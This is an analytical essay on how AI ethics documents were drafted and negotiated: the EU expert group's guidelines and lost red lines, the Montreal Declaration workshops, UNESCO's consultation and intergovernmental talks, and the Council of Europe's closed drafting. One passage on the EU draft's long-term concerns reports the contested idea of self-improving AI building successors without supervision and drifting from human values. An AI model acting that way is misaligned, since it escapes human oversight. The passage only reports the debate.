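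- **Autonomous weapons** raise "fundamental ethical concerns", and the group backed the European Parliament's call for a binding position on them. It also noted that they could reduce collateral damage.
- **Scoring of citizens** by public authorities endangers freedom and autonomy, "especially" when the authorities use it disproportionately or against fundamental rights. For scoring in a limited area, such as schools, people should "ideally" be able to opt out.
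- **Automatic identification** should start from the assumption that people have not consented. It is sometimes desirable, however, for example to detect fraud or the financing of terrorism.
- **Covert AI** is unacceptable because people must always know whether they are dealing with a machine. Yet two sentences later it is enough if they are able to ask.

The section opens with a note that it had "sparked lively discussions between the AI HLEG members, and we did not reach agreement". The members asked the public for help with the section.

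The draft did contain one red line, in the part on citizens' rights: "Citizens should never be subject to systematic scoring by government". This outright ban contradicts the qualified passage on scoring a few pages later. The most likely explanation is that different subgroups wrote the two passages and nobody reconciled them. In the final version, the group replaced the ban with a general remark that AI could harm citizens' rights and that these need safeguards. Revision therefore did weaken the text on this point, although the words "red lines" were already gone.

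The group also moved the critical concerns, which the draft had placed straight after the principles as uses of AI that could violate those principles. The final version puts them in a closing section with the beneficial uses, where readers can more easily take them for illustrations.

### Long-term risks

The draft had a fifth critical concern, which divided members even more. The High-Level Expert Group on AI called this subsection "highly controversial" and again recorded that it had not agreed. It gave three examples of what might one day be possible:

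- **Artificial consciousness**, meaning AI systems with subjective experience. In a footnote, the group warned that they might suffer on a large scale and might need rights.
- **Artificial moral agents**, which would reach their own moral judgements and act on them. The worry was that humans would no longer be clearly responsible for what such systems did.
- **Self-improving general AI**, which would build more powerful successors without supervision. Even if its designers had given it human values, it might not keep them as it changed.

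The argument for including these risks was that a very unlikely event still deserves attention if it would do enough harm. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that kills a million people means a thousand expected deaths, which is enough to justify some research. The weak point is the probability, because the group conceded in another footnote that nobody can calculate it for an event so rare that it may never have happened. Without a number, the same argument could support spending money on any imaginable catastrophe. Supporters can reply that not knowing the probability is a reason to study the risk, and the draft asked for little more than that.

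Smuha says members argued about this until the last hour of their last meeting before they adopted the guidelines. Most accepted that long-term risks were worth assessing, but members disagreed about whether these technologies posed such risks. People who commented on the draft were divided in the same way.

The final guidelines keep a short paragraph calling for regular assessment of longer-term concerns, so Klöver and Fanta are not quite right that the section "disappeared completely". The named technologies are now in a footnote, which notes that some people regard them as long-term concerns and many others find them unrealistic. This closely fits Smuha's description, since the group kept what most members accepted in the main text and moved what they disputed to the footnote. But the group deleted the explanations of why each technology might be dangerous, so readers of the final version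 can see that experts disagreed but not what the argument was about.

### The section on trade-offs

The group already knew in December that its principles could conflict. It gave the example of a developer who has to intrude on privacy because finding and correcting bias requires personal data. It also noted possible conflicts between the individual's point of view and society's. It advised developers only to go back to the underlying rights, involve an ethics expert, and document their trade-offs. It could not rank the ten requirements because it had declared them equally important, and had listed them alphabetically to show this.

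People who commented on the draft asked for more guidance, and the group added a section on trade-offs. Smuha quotes the most important additions, which limit when trade-offs are allowed. Under these limits, some rights and related principles, such as human dignity, "are absolute and cannot be subject to a balancing exercise". Developers who find no ethically acceptable trade-off should not go ahead with the system "in that form".

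The document puts human dignity beyond negotiation, so Metzinger overstated one of his criticisms when he told Klöver and Fanta that it contained "no more non-negotiable ethical principles".

He is still right about what matters in practice, because a red line rules out a use of AI, and the section on trade-offs names no use that violates dignity. Suppose a welfare office gives every claimant a fraud score and investigates those with the highest scores. A claimant might object that the office treats her as a data point instead of a person, which is close to how the group explained dignity in its draft. The office might answer that a human official reads every file before acting. Both can appeal to the guidelines, and the office decides. If the guidelines had included the rule "do not score citizens", the office would have had to stop or openly depart from them.

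### Metzinger's account and Smuha's

Metzinger says that he and Bergmann held several workshops and drew up a list of "red lines", and that members from industry then pushed to have the term deleted. In an article excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, he calls the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague".

The evidence for the various parts of the story is uneven:

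| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Metzinger and Bergmann led work on red lines | Commission slides and agenda |
| The term had gone by 18 December 2018 | The published draft |
| Members disagreed about the areas of concern | The published draft |
| Members from industry pressed for the deletion | Metzinger and Pachl |
| They threatened to walk out | Metzinger |
| Floridi and Dignum threatened to withdraw over long-term risks | Klöver and Fanta, who interviewed members |

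Metzinger had a personal stake because he had worked on both the red lines and the passage on long-term risks. The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, who was not a member of the group, wrote the day after publication that he had helped Metzinger with text late in the process and that the group had not used it. This confirms that Metzinger lost arguments about the wording, but it does not show why he lost them.

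There are also reasons to take him seriously. He signed the guidelines and, in a passage that Haggstrom quotes, calls their basis in European fundamental rights "excellent" and the choice of principles "at least acceptable". He complains that the group destroyed the substance on long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies. The two versions support him on all three, although "destroyed" is a strong word for concerns that the group moved and softened. Pachl independently names DIGITALEUROPE's director, Bonefeld-Dahl, as someone who made sure the term "red lines" was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment when Klöver and Fanta asked.

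The documents can't show whether threats were necessary. Under the consensus rule, a handful of members who honestly thought some facial recognition was justified could have kept the group from calling it a red line, and the final text would look the same with or without threats. Minutes of the meetings between 8 November and 18 December would be the best evidence, especially if they recorded who objected to the term and why.

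Smuha, who also had a stake as the group's coordinator, defends the outcome on two grounds. The first is that the group's mandate was for non-binding guidelines. This is a reply to people who wanted a law, but not to Metzinger's point about red lines, because a voluntary text can still contain prohibitions. The draft contained one when it said that governments should never systematically score their citizens. Prohibitions would have shown companies that chose to follow the guidelines what to avoid.

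Her second reason is stronger. In June 2019 the group published a second report with 33 policy recommendations, in which it called on the EU to explore binding rules for the critical concerns in the guidelines. According to Smuha, the group made proposals on AI systems that fail to identify themselves, surveillance of individuals and the scoring of citizens, which covers most of Metzinger and Bergmann's list. Soon afterwards, Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming president of the Commission, promised to propose legislation on AI within her first 100 days in office.

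"Explore" is a cautious verb, and the recommendations did not bind the Commission. But a legal ban also applies to companies that would have ignored a voluntary one. If the members who wanted red lines gave up the term in the guidelines in return for support for legislation, they made a good bargain, but no public document shows that anyone offered them that exchange.

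## Consulting the public and outside experts, and what consultation cannot do

The AI HLEG accepted public comments on its December draft for a little over six weeks. It received more than 500 responses, some of which contradicted each other. Drafters consult outsiders mainly to find out what they have missed and to make people more willing to accept the result. Whether they succeed depends on who takes part, what the organisers ask, and who rewrites the text afterwards.

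### Four ways to ask

In an open comment period, anyone can send written remarks on a draft. In workshops, small groups discuss it with a facilitator. For a citizens' assembly, organisers choose members by lot, give them information and time, and ask for joint recommendations. In an opinion survey, many people answer the same questions separately.

Suppose a draft says that employers must not use AI to watch workers' faces. In an open comment, a haulage company might point out that this would outlaw cameras that wake drowsy drivers. In a workshop, drivers might explain that they would accept an alarm in the cab but not a report to their manager. A survey could show how many drivers agree, and an assembly could recommend which uses to allow.

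Open comment is the cheapest form of consultation and the best at finding faults in wording, but it favours organisations that can pay someone to write. An assembly reduces this bias but does not remove it, because people can decline the invitation. Assemblies are also expensive, so they have few members.

### The Montreal Declaration

The Université de Montréal presented a preliminary version of its Declaration on 3 November 2017, at the end of a two-day forum. Nine researchers in fields such as philosophy, law and computer science had written it around seven values. The Montréal Declaration (2018) explains that they deliberately kept it simple and uncontroversial so that the public could complete it.

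More than 500 people then took part in 15 workshops. The team says in one place that the workshops lasted three months and in another that they ran from February to October. The three-month figure probably covers only the main series, since a workshop in Paris took place in October. Most workshops were either three-hour "world cafés" (informal discussions around tables) in public libraries or full-day meetings where citizens met experts, unions and companies.

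The organisers recruited through university networks, partners' websites and social media, but found that the libraries' own local efforts worked best. Men and women attended in nearly equal numbers, although the published gender figures cover only 227 people. Most participants had studied beyond secondary school, and the largest age group was 19 to 34.

Each group discussed a short story set in 2025. In one, Montreal has given driverless cars their own fenced lanes, and cyclists disrupt the cars because they know the cars will always stop for people. Eight citizens in a library wrote down their worries, discussed them for about 45 minutes and voted for the most important. They chose hacking, unequal treatment of poor neighbourhoods, and the loss of spontaneity in getting around. They then proposed remedies, including training for the public and an all-party committee to handle incidents,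 and wrote an imaginary 2020 newspaper headline about one of the remedies.

The team had seven values before the workshops and ten afterwards:

| Preliminary version, 2017 | Final version, 2018 |
|---|---|
| Well-being | Well-being |
| Autonomy | Autonomy |
| Democracy | Democracy |
| Responsibility | Responsibility |
| Privacy | Intimacy and privacy |
| Justice | Equity; inclusion |
| Knowledge | No separate heading |
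| None | Solidarity |
| None | Caution |
| None | Environmental sustainability |

The team gives reasons for most of the changes. It split "justice" because participants had used the word for both discrimination by biased systems and the unequal sharing of AI's benefits. The principle of caution came from repeated doubts about whether people could rely on AI systems. The group discussing driverless cars, for example, had itself added security to the list. The principle of sustainability came from concern about the natural resources that AI consumes.

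The origin of the solidarity principle is less clear, because the team does not include it in its summary of the issues that led to new principles. It may have come from discussions of human relationships, which AI "must not threaten" according to the final principle. At the Maison d'Haïti, a community centre, teenagers and pensioners discussed a story about a smart refrigerator and began talking about cooking as a way of showing affection, which other groups discussing the same story had not brought up.

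Two other decisions are harder to explain. Participants had ranked knowledge alongside well-being and justice, just behind their top priorities, yet the team removed its heading. They moved much of its content to other principles, putting digital literacy under autonomy and open research under democracy. Participants' discussions had also suggested a separate principle that people should be able to understand an algorithm's decision, but the team put this under democracy too.

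Eighteen people are credited with writing the final Declaration, including all nine who wrote the preliminary version. The report describes the final text as the product of "multiple deliberations and reflections" rather than a direct record of the workshops, and says there was no formula for choosing the principles. Outsiders therefore cannot check how much the workshops influenced the text. The team also ran online surveys, consulted experts and took part in the AI HLEG's work that autumn, so some of the new values could have come from those sources.

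There is some evidence that the authors kept more than what suited them. Most participants wanted to prevent monopolies and limit corporate influence. The final text calls for a variety of AI providers in every type of service so that monopolies do not form, even though one of the authors, Joëlle Pineau, directed Facebook's AI laboratory in Montreal.

### Do larger groups judge better?

The Montreal team also defends public involvement with a theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician. Suppose three people answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each has a 60% chance of being right. The chance that the majority is right is 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or about 65%, and it rises towards 100% as the group grows. But if each person has only a 40% chance, the majority is right about 35% of the time, and less often as the group grows.

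The theorem therefore holds only if people are right more often than not and judge independently. The team accepts that people who discuss a question don't judge it independently, but argues that good information and moderation guarantee that they will be right more often than not. However, a briefing can't guarantee that people will judge well. The theorem also assumes that the question has a correct answer, and there may be no correct way for a city to divide its streets between cyclists and driverless cars.

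The team's own example is a better argument. Public debate about driverless cars had concentrated on whom a car should hit when a crash is unavoidable. Eight library users with no special training raised concerns about spontaneity and about richer people's cars getting better treatment. A drafting group can benefit from hearing such concerns even if the people who raise them are wrong about much else.

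### Europe, UNESCO, Switzerland and Canada

Other organisers reached more countries or chose participants more carefully, but usually had less time:

| Consultation | Period | Participation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Declaration | February to October 2018 | More than 500 people in 15 workshops | Ten principles |
| EU guidelines | Six weeks, 2018–2019 | More than 500 written responses | Revised guidelines |
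| UNESCO Recommendation | June to August 2020 | More than 800 online responses, more than 500 people in regional meetings, and workshops | Revised draft, sent to member states |
| Swiss assembly | November 2025 | Survey of 734 residents, 40 citizens drawn by lot | 20 proposals |

UNESCO's consultation was the largest, drawing more than 50,000 comments in all by UNESCO's count. However, in the Internet Governance Forum's *OF21 Strengthening Implementation Capacities for AI Ethics* (2020), a speaker presenting the draft attributed them to the online part alone. One organisation could submit dozens of comments, so the total does not show how many people took part.

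Unesco's online consultation on AI ethics gave the public just over two weeks to reply. It opened on 15 July, according to The Business Standard's *Unesco starts global online public consultation on ethics of artificial intelligence*, and closed on 31 July, according to Computer Weekly's *Unesco launches global consultation on AI ethics*. The AI HLEG had allowed more than twice as long, though Unesco's text was meant for nearly every country.

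UNESCO held meetings in all its regions, and an announcement reposted by IFACCA (2020), the international federation of arts councils, mentions experts from 155 countries, as well as Google, Facebook and Microsoft. The number of countries doesn't show how many people took part from each region, because a country with one respondent counts as much as a country with a hundred.

Some of the outside advice on UNESCO's draft came partly from UNESCO itself. The UN System Chief Executives Board's *Input to the UNESCO Ad Hoc Expert Group on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* describes a joint comment from UN agencies, including those for children, labour and human rights. The other agencies had expertise to offer, but UNESCO led the group that wrote the comment. Gabriela Ramos, the UNESCO official who moderated the meeting to approve it, also headed the department that supported the Ad Hoc Expert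 Group.

In French-speaking Switzerland, a research centre at EPFL, the federal technology institute in Lausanne, organised a citizens' assembly with the University of Geneva and Demoscan, a project that runs such assemblies. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*, the assembly's 20 proposals centred on privacy, transparency and meaningful human control, with AI as a "good servant".

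Combining a survey with an assembly makes sense because each makes up for a weakness of the other. A random sample of 734 people can measure a majority view to within about four percentage points, but it records opinions people may have formed in seconds. The 40 members of an assembly have time to hear evidence and change their minds, but they are too few to represent every minority. If they were chosen purely at random, a group that makes up 5% of the population would have about a 13% chance of getting no seat. Organisers often set quotas to prevent this, but they can only do so for characteristics they think of in advance.

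In October 2025 the Canadian government gave the public 30 days to comment on its next national AI strategy, while a task force it had appointed worked to a similar schedule. Critics in civil society and universities objected that a month was too short and that the task force leaned towards industry. Some groups then organised their own consultation. An independent consultation can ask questions the government left out, such as whether the country should slow its use of AI, but the government has even less reason to act on the answers.

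### What people in four countries prefer

Surveys can also test whether drafters' priorities match other people's. Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, studied 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia. They used the eleven principles that Jobin and colleagues had found in ethics texts, describing each in a short phrase, such as "designed to be fair in operation".

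Each participant imagined seeing a doctor, applying for a bank loan or taking a course, and then chose between two AI systems eleven times. Each system had four of the eleven features, picked at random. The researchers used these choices to calculate a score for each principle, instead of asking participants to rank the list. They set solidarity at zero as the baseline.

Privacy came first (0.226), followed by justice and fairness (0.176) and transparency (0.155). Autonomy was ninth (0.049), and sustainability (0.016) could not be distinguished from solidarity, in last place. Jobin and colleagues found that privacy ranked only fifth in the published texts.

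The differences in preference are smaller than a ranking suggests. In the researchers' model, the chance of choosing one system over another is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where *d* is the difference between the two systems' total scores. If two systems differ only in that one offers privacy, the top-ranked principle, and the other offers solidarity, the lowest-ranked, *d* is 0.226 and people choose privacy about 56% of the time.

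Priorities also differed by country. Privacy and avoiding harm mattered much less to Chinese participants, who ranked fairness and transparency highest. Australians cared more than average about privacy and avoiding harm. In a further analysis, Carroll and colleagues placed 47% of all participants in a group they call "ethically disengaged", whose only clear preference was for responsibility. Chinese participants were the most likely to be in this group.

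The researchers conclude that developers of health systems for Western users can give sustainability and solidarity lower priority. The same conclusion doesn't follow for people drafting public principles, because participants were choosing a product for themselves, while most of the benefit of sustainability goes to others. Someone might pick the more private loan system and still vote for limits on the energy that data centres use.

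The Montreal Declaration gained three values after its workshops, and two of them ranked lowest in this survey. The participants were different, so the comparison proves little, but the questions probably mattered too. The Montreal organisers asked participants what kind of society they wanted. A drafter who wants to know whether the public values solidarity will get different answers from people asked as consumers than from people asked as citizens.

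### Who turns up

People who volunteer for a consultation are rarely typical of the people the text under discussion will affect, even when organisers try hard to include everyone. One example is the workshops on UNESCO's draft, which Algora Lab (a research group at the Université de Montréal) and Mila (Quebec's AI institute) ran using the method developed for the Montréal Declaration, according to the Declaration's *UNESCO's Open Dialogue On AI*.

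Noiseau, Lanteigne and colleagues (2021) report in *Le dialogue inclusif sur l’éthique de l’IA* that 611 people from 54 countries took part, slightly more than UNESCO's estimate of 500. Of these, 287 joined one of 37 small workshops lasting nearly three hours. The other 324 attended larger online events, which the organisers admit left less time to argue and reach a shared decision.

The organisers trained local facilitators who spoke participants' languages and knew their customs. Women made up 49% of participants, and 41% of those who answered a follow-up survey said they belonged to a marginalised group. But 73% had a university degree, 65% of survey respondents were aged 18 to 34, and nobody without an internet connection could join.

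Noiseau and colleagues reply that they wanted a range of arguments rather than a representative sample of the world's population. This is a fair defence when a workshop uncovers a problem nobody had noticed, since one participant is enough to point it out. It is weaker when organisers report agreement. Noiseau and colleagues found that several positions recurred across cultures. This was clearest where participants had similar education, social class and knowledge of AI, so graduates in different countries may agree with each other more than with their own neighbours.

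### Comments that contradict each other

Drafters also need a way to choose between incompatible comments. If 300 companies ask for a ban to be removed from a draft and 200 individuals ask for it to stay, counting responses would turn an open consultation into a vote among whoever chose to reply. Judging the arguments on their merits is better, but it still leaves the decision with the drafters.

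The dispute over long-term risks in the EU guidelines shows how little public comments can help. The public was as divided as the AI HLEG's members. The group compromised by putting the disputed technologies in a footnote, which it could have done without consulting the public.

UNESCO's experts faced the same difficulty on a larger scale. *AI Recommendation Regional Consultation UNESCO* (Evans, Strojin and Ruttkamp-Bloem, 2020) reports that people at a European meeting made a vast number of "conflicting and heterogeneous claims" about how to govern AI. The revised draft is dated 7 September, four weeks after the workshops ended on 10 August. If the 24 members of the AHEG had divided the 50,000 comments equally, each would have had more than 2,000 to deal with. Staff or software presumably sorted the comments first. If so, whoever designed the categories strongly influenced what the experts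 read.

### Questions that nobody asks

By the time people comment, the organisers have usually settled what the text is about. UNESCO's first version already contained 58 policy recommendations under 11 headings. Workshop participants judged whether the recommendations were sufficient, relevant and workable, so they mostly improved a structure they had not chosen.

Indigenous people from several countries objected to this in a session of their own. Noiseau and colleagues report that the participants called UNESCO's process tokenistic, said its agenda and results seemed fixed in advance, and complained that their session came near the end. They asked UNESCO to involve Indigenous peoples earlier and in earnest. The organisers largely accept the criticism. They knew of no earlier consultation with Indigenous peoples on the subject, and the experts had written the draft without Indigenous advice.

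People who reject the whole project fit especially badly into consultations. Noiseau and colleagues describe a French consultation on nanotechnology in which one participant insisted that the technology existed only to control living things for private profit. The organisers eventually excluded him and blamed a "failure of the recruitment technique". A discussion needs people who will listen to each other, but a group that loses everyone who refuses to compromise will look more united than the public is.

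Some people asked the Montreal team whether writing principles for AI was a way of condoning it, and why the team did not criticize it instead. The team thought the questions had merit, but answered that complaining would not stop or influence the technology, and invited critics to join in. The Declaration's title already committed it to the "responsible development" of AI, so it was easier for participants to argue about how to develop AI than about whether to develop it.

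*Co-Producing AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) describes the same pattern in the design of AI systems, where experts typically consult people in a single phase and keep control of defining the problem. The paper proposes starting with "co-framing", in which the people a system will affect help decide what problem it should solve, and later giving communities a veto. An ethics text could begin the same way, with workshops before the first draft. This would take longer and cost more. A participant in Mushkani and colleagues' workshops said that monthly meetings were possible only if the budget covered childcare and travel.

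### Comments without a reply

Drafters seldom have to say why they rejected a comment. The AI HLEG published no reason for dropping the principle of beneficence, so people who had defended it could not tell whether the group had considered their comments and disagreed or had never read them. Drafters cannot realistically reply to thousands of comments individually, but they could publish a table that groups similar comments and gives one reason for accepting or rejecting each group.

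The organisers of the UNESCO workshops announced two online sessions in October 2020 to discuss with participants what had changed in the draft (Algora Lab, *ODAI UNESCO*, 2020). Most organisers offer less than this, but the AHEG had made the changes, so Algora Lab was better placed to describe them than to give the reasons for them.

### Participation as display

Because of these weaknesses, some researchers suspect that consultation is often for show. Sloane, Moss and colleagues, in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2022), call this "participation-washing". They distinguish consultation, in which designers briefly ask people for their views, from participation as justice, in which people have a lasting relationship with the designers and a share of the power. An organisation could hold a few workshops and then present its product as if the public had shared in making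 it.

Noiseau and colleagues discuss a related criticism at length. Some scholars argue that public deliberation helps to legitimise a technology by giving people moral reasons to go along with it, and that the "rational consensus" it produces may really be the opinion of the most powerful. Noiseau and colleagues tried to guard against this in their own workshops by holding separate sessions for women and non-binary people and for Indigenous participants, and by asking facilitators to record remaining disagreements.

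Their main reply is that consultation enriches a text and gives it legitimacy. The evidence for the first benefit is decent. Comments on the EU draft showed that it confused law with ethics and lacked guidance on trade-offs, and the AI HLEG fixed both problems. Noiseau and colleagues say their report led the AHEG to put more weight on global inequalities of power, local conditions and the emotional effects of AI, although they are judging their own influence. Global Partners Digital (2021), a human rights organisation that had commented on UNESCO's first version, found the following year's draft "certainly an improvement". Member states had also sent comments by then, so the improvement can't be credited to the public alone.

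The argument from legitimacy is weaker. People may well accept a text more readily if they had a chance to influence it, but none of these organisers measured this. If people accept a text merely because a consultation took place, even if it changed nothing, the critics are right to worry. A consultation is legitimate when drafters can point to decisions they would have made differently without it.

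Even changes the public wins may not last if someone else approves the final text. When Noiseau and colleagues published their account in May 2021, they did not know whether participants' views would remain in the Recommendation, because UNESCO's member states were still negotiating it. States can also exclude outsiders from the drafting altogether, as they later did in the Council of Europe's talks on an AI treaty.

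## Negotiating a text between governments

Once governments take over a draft, changing a word means persuading countries that disagree about human rights, trade and sanctions. UNESCO's member states received the experts' draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in September 2020 and adopted the final text in November 2021. In UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021), Immolatrix Linda Geingos of Namibia describes the talks up to 25 June 2021, when delegates agreed on the wording.

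### From written comments to an agreed text

UNESCO gave states until the end of 2020 to comment in writing. Forty-eight states, about a quarter of the membership, and two observers did so. UNESCO's staff then spent January and February 2021 working the comments into a new draft with four values, ten principles and eleven policy areas. States were not yet negotiating with each other, so the staff had to reconcile their requests.

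In April, about 300 participants representing 102 states and 49 observers met online for a week. They got through roughly the first 25 of 141 numbered paragraphs and left at least five of those unresolved. At that pace they would have needed five or six weeks in total, but they had only one more week of formal talks, in June.

The chair, Adam Al Mulla of Kuwait, therefore held extra consultations between the two sessions. Over three weeks, 130 experts from 70 countries met on 12 days, for more than 40 hours in all, and worked through paragraphs 26 to 134. They discussed over 300 amendments, averaging about eight minutes each. Some paragraphs took many hours, so delegates must have dealt with most of the others quickly, often because a state withdrew an amendment that nobody else supported.

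The consultations could not decide anything. In June the full meeting approved most paragraphs one by one as the consultations had proposed them, and any state could ask to reopen a point. Delegates also had to settle the preamble, which the consultations had not reached. This arrangement allowed the text to meet its deadline, but it favoured countries with staff to spare. About 30 fewer countries took part in the consultations than in the formal sessions. A country that had stayed away could still object in June, but by then others had spent weeks negotiating the wording.

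### Which amendments counted

In April the chair proposed four criteria for deciding which amendments to discuss, and all the states accepted them. An amendment had to:

- be of high importance to the country proposing it;
- concern the substance of the Recommendation;
- preserve the effectiveness of a non-binding text;
- avoid points that delegates had already debated or could deal with elsewhere, and questions of style or specific language.

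The third criterion helped delegates who wanted to keep the text strong. Russia and Iran, for example, asked for a reference to domestic legislation in a paragraph on open data. Most other states replied that the Recommendation was not binding, that every country's laws would apply anyway, and that they had agreed not to weaken the text.

The fourth is harder to apply because states were negotiating over wording. Delegates argued in April and again in June about whether to call AI a "technological" system, although this looks like a question of style.

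The chair also enforced a deadline. He circulated the draft with April's amendments on 17 May, invited additions, and sent out the full collection on 31 May. He later refused to open discussion on Iran's request that the preamble mention the Tunis Agenda, a 2005 United Nations text on internet governance, or on Russia's new amendments on ethical impact assessment. A deadline like this stops a state from wearing the others down with last-minute demands. But Russia had a substantive objection, that the section on monitoring gave UNESCO too large a role in evaluating countries, and the deadline allowed the others to decline to negotiate over it.

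### How a bracket opens and closes

Negotiators put square brackets around words they have not agreed on, so that they can move on to the next paragraph. Suppose a draft says that people must "[always] be able to appeal to a human". One state insists on "always" and another refuses it. The negotiators can remove the brackets by deleting the word, replacing it with another, such as "normally", or waiting until one side gives in.

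In April, UNESCO delegates bracketed as disputed a paragraph on proportionality, the idea that nobody should use more AI than a legitimate aim requires. In June they withdrew their amendments, and the original wording passed. A paragraph on harm to people and communities also passed unchanged after long argument. Delegates settled a disputed list of grounds for non-discrimination by returning to a version that a working group had written in April and the full meeting had then rejected.

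Bracketing a passage therefore doesn't always lead to a compromise. Sometimes governments accept the original wording after having two months to consider it.

### What the compromises cost readers

In the draft of September 2020, UNESCO's experts described AI systems as "technological systems" that process information in a way resembling intelligent behaviour. Delegates disagreed over whether to call them "socio-technological" instead, a term that includes the people and institutions around a machine. They eventually dropped the adjective to cover the broadest range of systems. The Recommendation can therefore be cited for either view, which leaves open whether an audit should cover the people using a system as well as the software. Suppose a hospital's software ranks emergency patients accurately, but exhausted nurses follow its ranking even when a patient is visibly getting worse. An auditor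 who thinks of AI as technology will test the rankings and find nothing wrong, while one who thinks of it as socio-technological will also look at staffing.

The experts had filled several paragraphs of the preamble with the names of earlier documents. Delegates found long lists hard to agree on and likely to go out of date, so on 24 June they moved the contents of three of these paragraphs to an annex. Iran wanted the three paragraphs deleted altogether because it saw no consensus on their contents. The annex lists texts the experts had worked from, including the EU guidelines, the Montreal Declaration and the UN's guiding principles on business and human rights. Few readers will see it, because it is part of the rapporteur's report and not of the Recommendation.

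Russia asked to add "on a voluntary basis" to the paragraph that recommends applying the text. Several states thought this was already understood, but they accepted the words. When delegates reached the paragraph on the role of businesses, the last they discussed, those who wanted firm language argued that it did not need weakening because the text already said "voluntary". Russia recorded a reservation anyway. The phrase can mislead readers because parts of the Recommendation repeat duties that states already have under human rights treaties. A ministry might wrongly conclude that avoiding discrimination in its software is optional.

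A preamble gives the background and reasons for a text, and the later paragraphs recommend what to do. Iran and other states wanted an explicit mention of the right to development, which they thought especially important for developing countries. This right is a people's claim to take part in and benefit from economic and social progress. After arguing about where to put it, delegates added references to development in two paragraphs of the preamble and named the UN's 1986 Declaration on the Right to Development in a third. A government that wants help with computing power can quote these paragraphs, but they do not recommend that anyone provide it.

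States that lost an argument could ask the rapporteur to note their position. Nearly all delegates wanted to keep the provision that "AI systems should not be given legal personality themselves". Legal personality allows a company, for instance, to own property and be sued. If a delivery robot without legal personality injures a pedestrian, the pedestrian has to claim against a person or company, not the robot. Japan commented that there was no international consensus on the question and that states should not rule out the possibility.

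Russia and Iran objected to the phrase "whistle-blowers protection" because their laws had no such category, which would make the provision meaningless in their countries. Singapore questioned a sentence that might require developers to share code or data when they foresee serious threats to human rights. It pointed out that the sentence did not specify who should receive the code or data, and that sharing could compromise privacy, intellectual property and security.

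The Recommendation includes none of these objections. A Russian engineer who reports a dangerous system could read in it that whistle-blowers deserve protection, but would have to find the rapporteur's report to learn that Russia considered the words empty. Singapore's comment also identifies a gap that any country applying the sentence will have to fill.

Delegates also used several smaller devices:

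| Device | Case | Cost to the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Use a broad term to cover a narrow one | Teaching materials in "local languages, including indigenous languages", without "minority languages" | A state can deny that a minority's language is local, which was Russia's stated worry |
| Choose a weaker verb | Ethical standards help in "developing" AI norms, where the experts had written "harmonizing" legal norms | Countries with incompatible rules can all claim to follow the text |
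| Limit a task to the willing | UNESCO's work on impact assessment is for "interested Member States" | People gain nothing from it if their government is not interested |
| Offer a phrase in place of a refused demand | Iran wanted to mention "unilateral coercive measures", meaning sanctions, and got "including through multilateralism" | Nobody can tell that the phrase came out of an argument about sanctions |

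### Why the original wording usually survived

UNESCO's rapporteur names Iran in ten numbered paragraphs of the report, Russia in nine and no other country in more than two. The two countries didn't necessarily object most often, because the report tends to name states that asked for their position to be noted. Both failed to remove a reference to the precedence of human rights, and Russia also failed to change the term "gender diversity". The rapporteur writes several times that delegates rejected a proposal "by consensus" even though the state that proposed it still supported it.

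Consensus had made it easy to delete a passage in the EU's expert group, but at UNESCO it mostly protected the existing text. A state that wanted a change had to persuade the others, and if it failed, the original wording stood. It could have threatened to reject the whole Recommendation, but a non-binding text is rarely worth such a fight when a state can easily record an objection instead.

Under these conditions, whoever writes the starting text has a large advantage. Here, the experts drafted it and UNESCO staff revised it. Most of the concessions described above are in the preamble, where they matter least, so the talks probably weakened the recommendations less than a list of the disputes suggests. But the rapporteur concentrates on points that caused argument, so changes that states requested in writing or accepted without debate could have gone further.

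### The Council of Europe closes its drafting group

Governments negotiate more carefully over a treaty, because it binds the countries that ratify it. The Council of Europe's Committee on Artificial Intelligence began work in 2022 on a treaty about AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), which draws on interviews about the talks, reports that the European Commission and the United States dominated them, although only member states had a vote and neither is one. The Commission slowed the work until it had a mandate from EU governments in November 2022, because it did not want the treaty to conflict with the unfinished AI Act. Serious negotiation began only in spring 2023.

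According to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023), the committee decided in September 2022 that only potential parties to the treaty could sit in the group drafting it. Six organisations, including AlgorithmWatch and the Council's own conference of non-governmental organisations, asked to join or at least observe without speaking. Four member states supported closer observation. In January 2023 the committee noted these concerns and kept its decision, as the Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2023) confirms.

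The United States appears to have initiated the closed drafting. Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* cites a report by the news outlet Euractiv that Washington had asked for it so that countries' positions would not become public. Euractiv's sources also said that the committee never formally agreed to this in September and that its secretariat wrote the decision into the minutes under American pressure. The official report contradicts them. In either case, the committee openly confirmed the arrangement in January.

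Governments gave several reasons for excluding observers from the drafting sessions. Officials told Hoxtell that a smaller group would work faster and that, after leaks had complicated the talks, states would speak more candidly in private. The committee's chair, the Swiss diplomat Thomas Schneider, said that involving outsiders in a treaty had never meant opening every discussion to them. Campaigners, academics and companies had already helped an earlier committee with preparatory work between 2019 and 2021. As a safeguard, Schneider promised that the full committee would meet, with observers present, before and after every drafting session. Observers would receive the new wording and the reasons for it within days, and could propose changes.

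Merve Hickok, Marc Rotenberg and Karine Caunes criticised the decision in Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (2023). All three worked with the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), one of the excluded organisations. They argued that closed drafting broke the committee's terms of reference, and noted that the Council had recently updated its privacy convention with civil society taking part. They thought the committee was following the wrong precedent, the 2001 cybercrime convention, which mainly concerned police cooperation. CAIDP's *The CoE Convention on AI* adds that countries outside the Council of Europe sat in the drafting group while civil society did not. In a July 2023 letter, described in ECNL's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023), organisations taking part as observers said they deeply regretted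 their exclusion from the drafting group.

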